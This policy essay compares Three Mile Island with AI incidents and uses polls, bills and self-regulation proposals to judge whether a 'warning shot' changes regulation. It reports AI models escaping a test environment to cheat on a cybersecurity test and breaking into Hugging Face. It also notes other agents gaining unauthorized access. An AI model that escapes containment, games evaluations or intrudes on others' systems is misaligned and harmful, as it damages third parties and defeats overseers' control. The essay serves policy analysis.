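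The broadest changes remain proposals. One is a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described as possibly the most consequential in a generation. In June the NRC also proposed new licensing rules for nuclear materials (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure*). A September proposal covers oversight as well as licensing and would give existing plants more flexibility, according to Newsroom America. Other proposals would narrow environmental reviews and change a rule that protects people from radiation.

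Part of the pressure for speed comes from data centers' demand for electricity. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) questions whether the public should bear the risks of fast-tracked reactors if the power goes mainly to AI companies. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and approve new reactors within 18 months. The executive order also gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its rules, a deadline that passed in November 2026. In September, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said the work would continue "well into next year".

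## AI warning shots since 2022 and the Hugging Face incident

Another forum post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, also followed NickGabs in comparing an AI disaster with Three Mile Island. It was responding to people who thought the weak response to COVID-19 showed how the world would treat an AI disaster. A pandemic looks like a natural event, so there is no obvious culprit, whereas a meltdown can be blamed on the plant's owner. If journalists could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, the post argues, politicians would compete to condemn it and would impose costly rules on AI research.

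The post overstates its precedent by attributing the end of reactor construction to the accident's aftermath, when new orders had already collapsed. Its point about blame still holds. One commenter agreed that a large AI disaster would lead to strong rules, but worried that a small one would not, and thought small ones were more likely.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted that even a large disaster would help. Bensinger argued that making AI safe requires people to get many things right, and that a disaster would correct only how frightened they are. Legislators would base rules on whatever mistaken ideas they already held. The strictest rules would probably appear where developers were most careful, slowing those developers more than reckless ones elsewhere. The disaster might also come too late to buy useful time,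 or convince governments that AI was powerful enough to deserve more investment.

The history of Three Mile Island is a partial answer to Bensinger. The inquiries changed what regulators believed as well as how worried they were, shifting their attention from burst pipes to small failures and human error. But the investigators needed wide access and many months to do this.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to counting on disasters. Elmore considers it callous to hope for one and doubts that people would recognize it without preparation. If an AI system killed several thousand intensive-care patients, for example, one hospital might report a power failure and another a bad software update, and much of the public would lose interest before anyone established the cause. Elmore therefore wants advocates to do the slow work of persuasion now.

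### Eight criteria for a successful warning shot

A forum analysis from August 2026 lists eight conditions an event must meet to produce an effective response. It focuses mainly on preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and does not discuss Three Mile Island. The accident is still a useful test of the list because its consequences are known.

| Criterion | What it asks | Three Mile Island |
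|---|---|---|
| Likely | Is the event plausible? | Yes. A 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers |
| Timely | Is there still time to prevent something worse? | Yes. Most American reactor operation lay ahead |
| Visceral | Does it make an impression? | Yes, though nobody died. Officials debated an evacuation for five days |
| Sudden | Does it happen fast enough to create a shared moment? | Yes |
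| Unexpected | Does it surprise those who need to change their minds? | Yes for the NRC and the industry, less so for their critics |
| Attribution | Do people see the technology as the cause? | Yes |
| Backlash | Does it create hostility to further development? | Partly. Support for new plants fell sharply but soon began to recover |
| Response availability | Is a policy ready, with advocates in a position to promote it? | Partly. The NRC already had some resident inspectors, but many proposals came from the later inquiries |

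Three Mile Island does well on this list, but its lasting result was safer operation of existing reactors, which would disappoint anyone who wanted a warning shot to stop a technology. It is weakest on the last two entries, which suggests that those two determine what kind of response an event produces, while the others mostly determine whether anyone responds.

The analysis considers cyberattacks unlikely to serve as effective warning shots because people are used to them. It predicts that any backlash would turn into demand for AI that can defend computer systems. Its example is an attack on critical infrastructure, which would disrupt far more lives than the Hugging Face break-in did.

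### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had already reported the attack to the police without knowing whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They got out of OpenAI's test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to the test, and broke in to get it. They took thousands of separate actions over a weekend. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. Booth notes that the same behavior in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

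Smaller incidents had come first. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the event felt like a big warning shot from outside, but related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The day before the event's disclosure, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a different internal system that had gotten out of its restricted environment. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that a model called Mythos had gained unauthorized access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher.

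Like the 1977 leak at Davis-Besse, these were near misses of the kind the NRC began to collect after 1979. No American AI law covers near misses as broadly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats the case as evidence that the country needs better rules for sharing information. The Davis-Besse leak, which an operator stopped in time, would probably have fallen below the same threshold.

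### A warning or a control failure

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, called the incident an important wake-up call about loss of control and security at AI companies. He asked what people should expect of much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain these. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, again called for an international ban on developing it.

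The law professor Kate Klonick thinks this reading gives OpenAI too much credit. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) points out that the company had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards for the test and had failed to seal the environment. The security specialist Dan Guido called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Yet OpenAI's announcement emphasized how capable and persistent its models were, so its apology was also partly an advertisement. Klonick does not accuse OpenAI of staging the attack, but worries that lawmakers who accept the company's account will treat the models as unstoppable and fail to regulate the companies' carelessness.

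In *AI Governance*, Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) report that David Hoffman, a Duke University professor, similarly argues that the incident was a failure of governance and that voluntary self-regulation is not enough. A panelist in a Tech Policy Press discussion was impatient with the debate over hype, arguing that no laboratory would want such an incident.

Klonick's account resembles the Kemeny Commission's account of Three Mile Island, which also blamed people and organizations more than equipment. The accident was still a warning, and that finding showed regulators what to fix. The comparison is limited, though, because an AI model, unlike a relief valve, can search for a way around the people operating it. A better-sealed test environment would help, but the models' willingness to break into another company to raise a score is a separate problem that matters more as they get better at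 breaking in.

President Carter gave the 1979 inquiry to a commission from outside the industry. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI investigated itself, and two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, produced a separate postmortem. Both accounts were available by September 3, when Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026) discussed them on the Lawfare podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*.

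### Little movement in the polls

The clearest measure of the public reaction is a question that Quinnipiac University asked both before and after the incident. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The March edition had put the figure at 55%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The large increase came before that, from 44% in April 2025.

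Polls on the pace of AI development also show no clear jump, although their wording differs. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The share who thought progress was too fast was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in a September AP-NORC poll (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

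After Three Mile Island, by contrast, approval of new nuclear plants fell by 23 points between the New York Times and CBS polls. The comparison is imperfect. Those pollsters surveyed the public again eight days after the accident began, while Quinnipiac published its results ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time a brief reaction could have faded. Quinnipiac also asked about daily life, which a break-in at a technology company barely affects.

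Later events make it even harder to isolate the incident's effect. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by October, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. Such news would probably increase alarm, so if the Quinnipiac figure stayed level despite it, the Hugging Face incident is unlikely to have had a large lasting effect on answers to that question.

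All of this is consistent with the post's first claim, that a warning shot *can* move the public quickly, but it counts against assuming that the next one will.

The second claim, that prior attitudes and coverage matter more than an accident's size, has less support. Distrust of the industry was already widespread. In May, 78% of Americans told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. In September, 74% told Quinnipiac University that they had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Decades of films had also prepared the public for machines that escape control. If NickGabs is right, even a modest accident under those conditions should have produced a strong reaction, but the polls don't show one. Size may matter more than NickGabs claims. Possibly the incident instead confirmed what people already believed and so changed few minds.

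There is some evidence that feelings about AI grew stronger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but many other causes could have contributed over that period. The incident also did not make autonomous AI the public's main fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. These figures do not clearly support the post's 50% claim that confusion may increase fear.

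Support for rules is broad, however. Quinnipiac found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Much of this demand predates the incident. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in May that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

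NickGabs worried that an AI accident might divide the parties. YouGov's early June poll found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The two polls worded the question differently, which may explain part of the wider gap. Similar shares of both parties still told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority.

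### Laws, bills and promises

Lawmakers reacted faster than the public. On July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down or restrict their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Work on the bill almost certainly began before the disclosure, which supports the post's advice to have proposals ready before an accident.

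Klonick argues that a kill switch addresses the wrong problem, because it would not have sealed the test environment or made OpenAI liable for the damage. This criticism fits NickGabs's prediction that laws passed in alarm will tend to be ineffective. But the same bill also requires incident reporting, which Klonick considers useful, along with independent audits and security standards for internal tests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also pointed to incident reporting in Fortune (2026), as well as to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. People who disagree about whether the models "went rogue" can therefore support many of the same rules. Such agreement is a better basis than shared fear for the broad coalition in the post's fourth claim, though it has not yet produced a law.

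Other American responses were promises or proposals. The White House accord of September 29 is voluntary. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

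The European Commission has more power to act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. Like the NRC in 1979, the Commission can respond without a new law, because legislators created its powers before the accident.

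In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that regulation will work. He argues that rules would have to be global, which looks impossible, and that AI companies' money will weaken national rules. He would turn policy toward defense, which is also where the August analysis predicted the backlash from a cyberattack would lead.

It is too early to score the post's 80% claim about legislation. As of December 5, about four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At the same point after Three Mile Island, in mid-August 1979, the Kemeny Commission had not yet reported and INPO did not exist. Congress passed its main changes in 1980.

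### Could AI companies copy INPO?

The post expected industry to do better than legislators, and OpenAI has made some changes. The employee who spoke to Booth said that the company did not monitor models by default during evaluations. OpenAI said in October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitored every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November it announced agreements for four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to work inside the company. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

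The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj has argued for going further and learning from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. Utilities inspect and grade one another's plants through INPO, which worked under conditions that AI companies only partly share.

Utilities joined because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. AI companies also face some shared risk, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules on the others. But American utilities mostly served separate territories, so they lost no customers by helping a neighbor run its reactor safely. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same customers, so one may gain business if the other suffers an embarrassing breach. An inspector borrowed from a rival would also see valuable secrets. Using assessors from outside research groups reduces that problem, but it loses the pressure that utility executives felt when they had to explain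 a bad grade to their peers.

INPO's inspectors could also compare a plant with demanding standards for a fairly stable technology, while AI companies have fewer such standards to draw on. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that nuclear engineers and large technology companies have very different ideas of what is safe. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect sensitive systems from the internet, while OpenAI's test environment kept a connection to a service for downloading software. AI companies could adopt physical isolation now, but a lasting standard would be harder to write because models may soon be better than people at finding ways out.

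The largest difference is the government's role. INPO operated alongside the NRC, which licensed every plant and could close one. AI companies have no comparable federal licensing agency. The government can still intervene, as it did in June when the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from the public. But Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover a company's internal use of its models, and the Hugging Face incident began during internal use. INPO's pressure on the owner of Peach Bottom worked while the NRC was keeping the plant shut. OpenAI's assessors can criticize the company in public, but no regulator can back them up by suspending a license to run tests.
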